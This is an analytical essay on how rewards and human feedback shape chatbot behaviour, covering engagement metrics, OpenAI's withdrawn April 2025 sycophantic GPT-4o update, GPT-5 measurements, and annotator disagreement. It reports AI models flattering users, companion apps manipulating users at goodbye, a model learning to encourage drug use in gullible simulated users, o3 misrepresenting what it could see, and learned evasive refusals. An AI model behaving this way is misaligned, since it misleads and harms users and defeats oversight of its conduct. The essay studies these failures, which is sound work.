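The companies' case for engagement is simplest for entertainment. Irvine and colleagues argue that a social chatbot is meant to be engaging, and that people who find one captivating will talk to it longer and return more often. Higher engagement can also reflect improvements in the product. In Meta's tests on user prompts, characters wrongly refused 48.8 per cent of the time in version 9 and 20.4 per cent in version 15, and people presumably talk more to a character that answers them.

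Return visits are harder to justify as a measure of success for a product meant to improve people's health. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) work on Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. They would rather measure symptoms, but questionnaires burden users, and those who drop out don't complete them. An app records return visits automatically. They reason that people have to return in order to benefit, and they cite research in which people who used Ash more also showed greater improvement on a standard depression questionnaire.

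That research found an association, and people who are getting better may be more willing to continue. Someone who has recovered may also stop using the app, which would lower its retention. Zhu and colleagues do not treat retention as a sufficient goal, and their simulations show why. They trained a model to predict 39 kinds of user behaviour, rewarded different combinations of these behaviours, and ran the resulting chatbots with simulated users. A separate model predicted whether those users would return.

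Rewarding only signs of a good relationship with the chatbot, such as agreement and appreciation, achieved 97 per cent of the predicted retention gain of the reward mixture the company eventually used. Signs of distress also fell, but users wrote shorter messages, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that they were disclosing less rather than feeling better. Rewarding long messages increased distress and brooding over problems.

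The company chose a mixture of 26 signals that raised positive feelings and appreciation without significantly changing distress. It trained a model on this mixture with DPO and reports that the model significantly improved retention in a live A/B test. It tested the harmful combinations only in simulation, so real users might have reacted differently to them. The live test did not measure symptoms.

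*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that chatbots tuned for engagement are optimized for the user's next interaction rather than for long-term well-being. It says they keep users engaged through validation, and that always affirming a person's view of a problem may prolong the problem. Some participants in the research could describe this flattery but still felt drawn in by it, which suggests that awareness may not be enough to protect users.

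*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines companion apps that send manipulative messages when a user tries to say goodbye. It includes an experiment designed to separate several reasons for staying, including enjoyment, curiosity, guilt and anger. A user who feels responsible for the chatbot's feelings may stay, and an angry one may write more to complain. Measures such as conversation length count all of these as engagement. Meta's heart reward taught a model to say goodbye too soon, but a reward for the number of messages would encourage a model to put off goodbyes.

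An average can also hide harm to a minority of users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on feedback from simulated users. In conversations resembling therapy, some gullible users gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged a harmful desire, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2 per cent of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from what they had written about themselves and encouraged their harmful desires, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

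The users were artificial, and the researchers concede that parts of their set-up were unrealistic, so the experiment cannot show how often this happens in a real product. But it exposes a gap in the live tests described here, whose results are averaged over all users or broad types of conversation. Harm to one user in 50 would hardly change such an average. If the affected users gave more hearts or sent more messages, the harm would count as an improvement. The trained models also often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

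Neither side has the evidence to settle this, because none of the live tests at Chai, Meta or Slingshot reports whether users were better off. A company that already assigns users at random could survey both groups weeks later, including people who had stopped using the product. Those former users would be the hardest to reach but probably the most informative, since some would have left because the chatbot helped them and others because it did not.

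## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. By 27 April the company had concluded that the new version was too eager to please. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement issued after the rollback, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company published a fuller post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

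The updated model's flattery was easy to spot. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". They also describe users complaining that the chatbot called them geniuses. OpenAI described more worrying behaviour, writing that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company added that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier.

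### Several changes at once

According to the post-mortem, OpenAI updates ChatGPT by testing many small training changes separately, combining them into one model and then evaluating that model for launch. The reinforcement learning stage uses a weighted mix of rewards, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

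The April update included changes to user feedback, memory of past conversations and the freshness of the data. It added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to replies. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company believes the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Meta's researchers also found this bias in thumbs-up data from their AI characters. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

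A calculation with made-up reward scores shows how changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model is initially equally likely to give a candid answer or a flattering one. The table gives the reward scores for the two answers. The "other change" stands for anything else in the update that favours flattery.

| Rewards used in training | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Flattering share after training |
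|---|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | 3.0 | 2.0 | under 0.01% |
| Primary + thumbs | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8% |
| Primary + other change | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0.7% |
| All three | 3.3 | 3.4 | 73% |

The last column applies the e^(r/β) formula behind DPO, with β at 0.1. Either new reward alone reduces the candid answer's lead but leaves it well ahead, so a team testing one change at a time would see hardly any flattery. With both, the lead disappears and most answers are flattering. The primary reward stays the same in this example, but it loses its influence because training depends only on the total reward.

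OpenAI has not published its rewards or their weights, so the calculation shows only that the company's explanation is possible. The post-mortem reports no experiment that isolates any of the changes. To test this explanation, OpenAI would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and measure sycophancy in every version.

The published accounts also leave some doubt about how new the thumbs reward was. In its first statement, OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the ways it teaches its models, but in the post-mortem it calls them an additional reward signal in this update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, the software developer Willison (2025) was surprised that the company seemed to be using the ratings in this way for the first time, since it had collected them for years. OpenAI's two statements could both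 be accurate if it had previously used the ratings less directly, but the company doesn't explain the difference.

### What the checks measured

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before launch, including offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The offline results generally looked good. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discourages it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so such a test was already feasible.

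OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a crime. They also covered high-stakes questions about topics like suicide and health. Excessive praise for an ordinary user's business plan would pass because it fell into neither category. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress, not to decide whether to release a model.

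OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, tracking thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The results suggested that these users liked the model. Relying on thumbs ratings weakened the test because OpenAI had also added this kind of rating to the training reward. If flattery earns a thumbs-up during training, it will earn one during the test as well. A measure not used in training, such as whether the model corrects a user's factual mistake, would have been a more independent check.

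Hands-on testing came closest to catching the problem. Experienced staff talk to each candidate model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". This time, some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to the post-mortem, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores and satisfied test users because of a few subjective remarks. It launched the model and later called this the wrong decision. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was following the automated evaluations and A/B tests instead of its testers. That judgement is easier to make afterwards. A company that tests many candidates will often hear that one feels odd, and OpenAI does not report how often its testers have raised similar doubts about models that turned out well.

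### What employees told the New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Four employees told them that the April version, known internally as HH, had stood out from a handful of candidates in the A/B tests. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's post-mortem mentions "usage patterns" but not return visits, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not give the size of the difference.

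By April 2025, according to the newspaper's article, the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure inside OpenAI. The company's spokesperson defended the measure to the newspaper by saying that people return to a product they find useful. That is often true, but people may also return to one that praises them. If the employees are right, the incident is a direct counterexample to using return visits as a sign that a chatbot is good for people.

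The employees' account of the hands-on testing also differs from OpenAI's. Three of them said that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. A member of the team said that HH had felt off, and the article describes it as too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, unless the discussion never reached the formal review.

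The disagreement affects the remedy. If nobody had identified the problem, OpenAI mainly needed a better test. If a team had identified it but been overruled, a better test would help only if its result could outweigh favourable user metrics.

The article reports that teams examining HH found they had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked. This agrees with OpenAI's first statement, which blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, but it is a simpler explanation than the post-mortem's because it leaves out the interaction between several changes. Neither the article nor the post-mortem includes data that would let an outsider choose between their explanations.

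A reward introduced in April cannot be the whole explanation for the sycophancy if the version from late March, known internally as GG, was already sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI then restored GG because it did not want to lose that update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It described GG as more balanced, which it may have been compared with HH.

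The company withdrew HH quickly because the behaviour was so blatant that people mocked it in public. A milder version remained the default for months. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalised and three died. The cases cannot establish how much sycophancy contributed, and HH was available for only a few days, but they suggest that the risks extended well beyond one bad release.

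The incident proves that a visibly sycophantic model can pass every check at a leading company and reach hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI might have avoided the problem by giving thumbs ratings less weight or strengthening the primary reward, so the incident does not prove that training on such ratings always produces flattery. OpenAI withdrew HH because its behaviour fell short of the company's expectations. The public evidence does not establish that most users disliked it, and OpenAI has published no ratings or data on return visits from after the full release.

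### Promises and later measurements

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems, including those involving personality and deception, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight and let some users try new versions early. In its first statement, OpenAI had promised to base training more heavily on long-term satisfaction, but it did not explain in either document how it would measure that.

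The clearest evidence of improvement is in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on safety tests of the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. In training GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of messages chosen to provoke bad responses, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040.

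OpenAI also sampled replies from early A/B tests. Among free users, sycophantic replies were 69 per cent less common with the main GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o, and among paying users they were 75 per cent less common. The offline score fell by 64 per cent, so the two measurements roughly agree. The A/B results are better evidence than benchmark scores alone because they come from ordinary conversations.

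The live figures have no baseline, however, so they do not show how common sycophantic replies still were. OpenAI called the measurement preliminary and gave no margin of error. It compared GPT-5 with the GPT-4o version then in use, not the withdrawn one. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other respects, so the improvement cannot all be credited to the new reward.

Training against a sycophancy score can also make sycophancy harder to measure. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, accepts that making the flattery less blatant was a large improvement but argues that models may learn to flatter in ways people do not notice. A grader that misses subtle flattery would neither penalise it in training nor count it afterwards. OpenAI did not state in the system card whether it used the same grader for both. Human reviewers or a separately developed test could help check for flattery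 that the grader missed.

In later reports, OpenAI says more about emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. In autumn 2025 the company added emotional reliance and mental health to the standard tests it runs before releases. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), an update of 3 October, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced inadequate responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 per cent. Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy, but either can occur without the other. For example, a chatbot can praise a terrible essay without making its author dependent on it.

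OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) and *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) are system cards for ChatGPT's default models. None has a section on sycophancy, and they don't show whether the improvement measured in August 2025 lasted.

They do report tests of emotional reliance, in which simulated users try to draw the model into bad behaviour over a long conversation. In the August card, 98.9 per cent of replies from the previous default model, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 96.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, its two replacements. Violations rose from about 1 reply in 90 to about 1 in 26 for Sol. OpenAI regarded Sol as largely comparable with its predecessor on these tests, apart from a statistically significant decline on self-harm, where compliance fell from 96.7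 to 90.1 per cent. The tests are deliberately difficult, so users would encounter violations much less often than these figures suggest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, did better than Sol on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm.

OpenAI released Sol despite the decline on self-harm because live experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate why the offline and live results differed. It had given the same explanation in March, when GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on self-harm. These decisions don't necessarily break OpenAI's promise about launches, since it never said that every decline would stop a release. The live check was better than the one in April 2025 because it tested for harmful replies rather than whether users were pleased. Still, a live experiment can easily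 miss a rare harm, and OpenAI did not report in the cards how many conversations it reviewed.

Outside groups have tested some of the same behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but it missed harmful patterns that developed over many messages. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had earlier studied users' well-being with OpenAI, also found a significant improvement in simulated crises. GPT-5 still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. These results support OpenAI's claim that the newer model was safer for people in distress, but they do not measure how often the model agrees with a bad idea in an ordinary conversation.

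### The cost of being less agreeable

Some users told OpenAI that GPT-5 seemed colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Altman announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users can now choose among several personalities. Also in October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily active users 5 per cent by the end of the year.

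OpenAI kept GPT-4o available until February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, perhaps 100,000 people, and that many of them protested against its retirement. They are a small and self-selected group, so the average user may not share their attachment. Their reaction still illustrates how hard it is to use satisfaction to decide how agreeable a chatbot should be, because some of the people most satisfied with GPT-4o valued the warmth that OpenAI was trying to moderate.

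### Other habits that rewards produced

GPT-5's system card also discusses models that misrepresent what they have done. OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts and found that o3, an earlier reasoning model, responded deceptively 87 per cent of the time, for instance by answering as though it could see the chart. The company suggests that such behaviour can arise during reinforcement learning because a grader may mistakenly give a high reward to a confident answer. It trained GPT-5's reasoning model on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. That model responded deceptively 9 per cent of the time on the missing-image test. The remedy was successful and the general explanation is plausible, but OpenAI does not identify the reward that caused o3's behaviour.

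OpenAI traced a more harmless habit much further. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The company was not alarmed until the numbers rose again with GPT-5.4.

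The source was "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. It accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. The instruction to use playful language in its system prompt explained part of the difference. OpenAI then compared responses to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for responses that contained those words.

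This still did not explain why goblins appeared for people who had never chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both settings, although the reward applied only with the prompt. The company concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. It said the habit could also grow because some high-reward responses contained goblins, developers reused model-written responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learned the habit from those examples. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins.

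The evidence here is stronger than for the GPT-4o update because OpenAI identified a particular reward and checked which responses it favoured. The evidence is still incomplete because a third factor could have raised mentions in both settings. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training data at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, would be a more direct test.

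OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4. But OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model mentioned goblins even more, though it never offered the personality. For Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI used a quick fix like the one from the Sunday night in April 2025, adding an instruction to the prompt to suppress mentions of goblins.

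## Studies of the people who give the feedback

OpenAI found the source of the goblins by checking which answers a reward favoured. Faults that start with the people giving feedback are harder to find, because two careful people often prefer different answers without either making a mistake. These disagreements can't be detected in a project that collects only one judgement per comparison. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one so that they could get through more comparisons. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that very few public datasets contain several judgements of the same item.

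### How often annotators agree

The table gives agreement rates from the early projects and from two benchmarks. *RMB* (2024) tests reward models using students' judgments of answers, and *HREF* (2024) tests how well models follow instructions. Two people picking at random between two answers would agree half the time.

| Project | People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | labellers with each other | 72% |
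| Ouyang and colleagues | contractors who produced training data | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | contractors who produced none | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |
| *HREF* | four annotators per item | 67.0% |
| *RMB* | students judging helpfulness | 70% |
| *RMB* | students judging harmlessness | 86% |

OpenAI gave a screening test to the contractors who produced its training data, but a second group who did not take the test agreed with each other more often. Anthropic spot-checked its crowdworkers' writing rather than selecting them for accuracy, assuming that people who wrote well would also judge well. Anthropic's Bai and colleagues called the resulting 63 per cent agreement poor, but the crowdworkers were judging open-ended conversations, which may be harder to compare than summaries.

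Labellers agree less often on harder comparisons. In the summarisation project, agreement ranged from about 65 per cent, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85 per cent, for the most proficient on the easiest. The researchers themselves agreed only 65 per cent of the time on the hardest comparisons. When they discussed a comparison first, they agreed about 95 per cent of the time, either because someone pointed out an error the others had missed or because someone was persuasive.

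*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports even less agreement. The researchers and their hired annotators made the same choice 38 per cent of the time when judging sentiment and 46 per cent when judging summaries; guessing would have given 25 per cent. The paper calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the annotators who trained it, since a good result shows only that the model has learned to satisfy those people.

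Other datasets report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For a choice between two equally popular answers, 72.6 per cent agreement is a kappa of about 0.45. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset with about 1,000 annotators, uses a weighted version for ratings from 0 to 4, in which a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the vendor had at least two people review every annotation. Review can raise kappa by removing careless mistakes, but also by bringing annotators into line with the reviewers' taste.

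### How noisy labels limit a reward model's score

Disagreement among annotators limits how accurate a reward model can appear. Suppose that most people prefer one answer in each pair, and that each annotator picks it 75 per cent of the time. A reward model that always predicts the majority's preference will be marked wrong whenever an annotator chose the other answer, so its measured accuracy will be 75 per cent.

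Noise also shrinks the differences between models. If a reward model predicts the majority view with accuracy a, and each label matches that view with probability p, the measured accuracy is

a·p + (1 − a)(1 − p),

provided the two kinds of error are independent. With p at 0.75, a model that improves from 80 to 90 per cent will seem to improve only from 65 to 70. Since the visible gain is half the real one, a developer needs about four times as many test comparisons to detect it.

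Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of p, the probability that an annotator matches the majority, which nobody can observe directly. Two annotators agree when both match the majority or both depart from it, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.75 this is 62.5 per cent, almost exactly the rate of agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. The 72.6 per cent agreement among InstructGPT's annotators implies a p of 0.84.

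That calculation treats every comparison as equally difficult. At the other extreme, if some comparisons are obvious and people choose at random on the rest, the highest possible score equals the agreement rate. A perfect predictor of the majority view would therefore score between about 73 and 84 per cent on labels like InstructGPT's, and between about 63 and 75 per cent on labels like Anthropic's. Anthropic's final reward model matched crowdworkers 74 per cent of the time on answers from its original model, so it may have had little room to improve.

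Collecting more labels per comparison raises the limit. If each annotator is right 75 per cent of the time, the majority of three is right about 84 per cent of the time. All three agree on only 44 per cent of comparisons, but when they do, they are right 96 per cent of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that using the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. The formula predicts 78 per cent if the researchers made mistakes as often as the labellers.

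### Meta's experiment with three annotators

Nie and colleagues tested the effect of label noise while developing Meta's AI characters. They took pairs of replies from user conversations and had three annotators independently choose the more engaging reply in each pair. They built three training sets from these choices. The first contained only pairs on which all three annotators agreed, the second every label, including conflicting ones, and the third one randomly chosen label per pair.

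They trained two kinds of reward model on each set. A pointwise model scores each reply separately, while a pairwise model reads both before choosing. The table compares the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly with that of a baseline without this training.

| Training labels | Pointwise, single-label test | Pointwise, unanimous test | Pairwise, single-label test | Pairwise, unanimous test |
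|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.0 | 66.8 | 59.1 | 67.1 |
| Unanimous only | 59.0 | 70.9 | 60.6 | 72.9 |
| All labels | 58.9 | 70.6 | 61.5 | 72.1 |
| One random label | 60.2 | 71.0 | 60.7 | 72.5 |

Training barely improved the pointwise model's results on single labels, but raised them by about four points on unanimous labels. The pairwise model gained 1.5 to 2.4 points on single labels and 5 or more on unanimous ones. A team that tested only on single labels might have abandoned a useful reward model.

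The quality of the training labels, by contrast, made almost no difference. Random errors in training labels push a model's scores in both directions and largely cancel, so the model can still learn which kind of reply usually wins. Errors in test labels, however, lower the measured accuracy no matter how many comparisons the test contains. With a fixed budget, it may therefore make sense to buy one label per item for a large training set and several per item for a much smaller test set. Nie and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so the differences of less than a point between training sets may be due to chance.

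The summarisation project supports the advice about training data. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth including, and that leaving out workers with poor agreement did not help. The same reasoning does not apply to errors that most annotators share, because those errors do not cancel out. Nie and colleagues also warn that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement than judgements of which reply is more engaging.

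Test sets limited to questions on which all raters agree leave out contested cases. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) uses a harmlessness test of 500 questions on which four crowdworkers all agreed. A model could do well on such a test and still handle contested requests badly, and those may be the requests that cause complaints in a live product.

### When disagreement is not an error

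Collecting more labels per item can reduce noise, but it cannot resolve differences in taste. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF, the dataset from Anthropic's early assistant, are noisy. Calling a label noisy assumes that the comparison has a correct answer, which many comparisons lack.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 contested comparisons from each of two datasets to find out why annotators disagreed. Annotators often differed over how long an answer should be or how to organise it, and their judgements of creative work depended on personal taste. They also disagreed about refusals, even when both answers refused and differed only in how they did so. Earlier research had found that annotators favour long answers on average, but many individuals prefer short ones.

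Real users differ in the same way. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to summarise the preferences of 5,000 people from their chat histories. About 50 per cent wanted full answers with background information, 36 per cent wanted concise ones, and the rest had no clear preference. A reward model that favours either length will therefore be wrong for a large minority of users.

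Researchers need to know who gave each label to separate noise from disagreement. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each rating to a pseudonymous identifier and a detailed profile of the participant. It covers 1,500 English-speaking participants from many countries, including samples that match the census populations of Britain and the United States, and many of the conversations concern values or cultural controversies. Researchers can therefore compare different people's views and check whether one person's ratings are consistent.

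*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave to pairs of similar prompts, and counted scores at least 15 points apart as a conflict. The typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores on more than half of these pairs, and the typical annotator in PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful content, did so on about a third. Some of these conflicts may be reasonable, because similar prompts are not identical and few people use a long numerical scale consistently. But if people contradict themselves this often, a difference between two people's scores is weak evidence that they hold different values.

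*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes research in which the preferences implied by annotators' ratings differed significantly from those in their rankings.

Where groups of labellers do prefer different answers, the make-up of the workforce can decide which answer wins. Suppose 70 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another prefer the shorter of two answers. The shorter answer wins with 64 per cent of the labels if the first group supplies 80 per cent of them, but loses with 46 per cent if that group supplies 20 per cent. Of 21 summarisation labellers who answered an optional survey, 45 per cent were American, 30 per cent were Filipino and none was over 60. About 20 people produced most of Anthropic's early data, too few to represent a large user base.

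### How confident wording hides errors

Some annotator errors are systematic, so adding annotators does not remove them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) examined this by asking annotators to judge generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Assertive wording distorted their judgements of how many errors an answer contained, and they preferred the more assertive answers overall. Their preference scores also underweighted factual mistakes and inconsistency. The paper also reported preliminary evidence that RLHF may make models disproportionately assertive, though most of its analysis concerned annotation rather than training.

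Anthropic's early reward model had a similar weakness. In three of its most confident errors on a set of test comparisons, it scored a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. The worst error was on a question about American presidential elections. The better answer was an admission of not knowing, but the model gave a much higher score to one that included a claim of having searched Google and wrong numbers for the electoral college. Bai and colleagues point out that researchers wrote the misleading answer, so it may have been unlike anything in the training data.

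Good instructions may reduce such biases. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) had a language model classify the reasons annotators gave for their choices. About 90 per cent mentioned factors close to the dataset's own criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, while 5.9 per cent mentioned style and 1.4 per cent mentioned agreement with the user. The researchers credit guidelines that told annotators to concentrate on substance. But someone misled by a confident tone would sincerely cite correctness as the reason, so stated reasons cannot rule out the bias. A better test would give annotators two versions of one answer that contain the same error and differ only in tone.

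### Guidelines, pay and time

Stiennon and colleagues paid their labellers by the hour, ran a shared chat room and office hours, and dismissed the lowest performers. They also inserted a standard comparison into most batches to see whether labellers' criteria drifted, and found little change. Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that diverse data would make up for lighter checking.

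Crowdworkers' freedom to use their own judgment affected how the assistant behaved. *Constitutional AI* reports that they rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and that the assistant learned to be evasive, sometimes for the rest of a conversation. An annotator with no clear rule for a sensitive request may well consider the evasive answer the safe choice.

How a company pays annotators also affects how carefully they can work. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, than on Mechanical Turk, where they paid per task. But Mechanical Turk workers were faster and produced about 80 per cent of the data. When workers pointed out that a slower model was reducing their earnings, Anthropic raised the rate.

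Journalists describe harsher conditions among the contract workers who rate Google's AI products. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarises a Bloomberg investigation from when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. Workers at the contracting firms Appen and Accenture reportedly reviewed answers very quickly for as little as $14 an hour.

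A September 2025 Guardian investigation, reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), covered raters at another contractor, GlobalLogic. Futurism's summary of the investigation, *AI Grunt Work*, mentions tight deadlines and guidelines that changed quickly. One rater told the Guardian they had no idea how Google would use their work. This matters for quality as well as morale, because an annotator who does not know what an answer is for has to guess what would make it good.

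From 2023, GlobalLogic used skilled "super raters", including writers and teachers, to review and rewrite the output of Gemini and Google's AI search summaries. In April 2025, GlobalLogic employees published a letter demanding fairer pay and job security. The Nation (2025) reports that GlobalLogic declined to comment, and cites an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. Layoffs followed. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* recounts a Wired report on the layoffs, based on accounts from dismissed workers and from current employees who spoke anonymously.

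Similar complaints come from other countries. SOMO, a research organisation that studies multinational companies, cites reports that Kenyan data workers earned very low wages and were exposed to unsafe content, and that a platform in Brazil made workers give up the right to collective legal action. These accounts rely heavily on workers who chose to speak, and they do not measure whether poor conditions made the labels less accurate. Deadlines probably affect fact-checking, and a company could test this by randomly giving some annotators more time.

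Specialists may produce better labels for technical questions. More than half of the 40,476 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) came from specialists in science, programming or particular languages, and overall agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.89. Kappa also exceeded 0.8 on the general questions, so specialist knowledge cannot fully explain the high agreement.

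### Labels written with a language model's help

Annotators can now ask a language model which answer is better, whether or not the project allows it. The annotation guidelines for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, cover the use of language models and web search. The project also had language models label comparisons, guided by up to eight similar examples.

Researchers worry more about undisclosed AI use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed people who run crowdsourcing studies about what made them suspect it, how reliable their detection tools were and whether they had changed their methods. It also asked them whether they had used AI to complete the survey.

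A model could improve an annotator's label, for example by finding a factual error that the annotator would have missed. But if three annotators consult the same chatbot, they will tend to repeat its mistakes, and a unanimous label will be much less reliable than the calculation for independent annotators implies.

### What users write when an answer disappoints them

Chatbot users rarely press a rating button, but their next message often reveals what was wrong with the response. Someone who replies "Could you label the y-axis?" has pointed out a fault in the chart without intending to provide training data. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) extracted more than 170,000 pieces of such feedback from stored chats and found more of it in newer conversations.

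Jin and colleagues measured how common this is in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They used GPT-4o to classify every user message.

| Type of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.5% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.3% |

Excluding first requests, about 36 per cent of messages contained feedback, and there were 21 feedback messages for every message that contained praise. After the fifth turn, the share of messages with feedback rose to 83 per cent. Satisfied users can leave without commenting, so the imbalance does not mean that most answers were bad. Long conversations may also overrepresent people who still lack what they came for.

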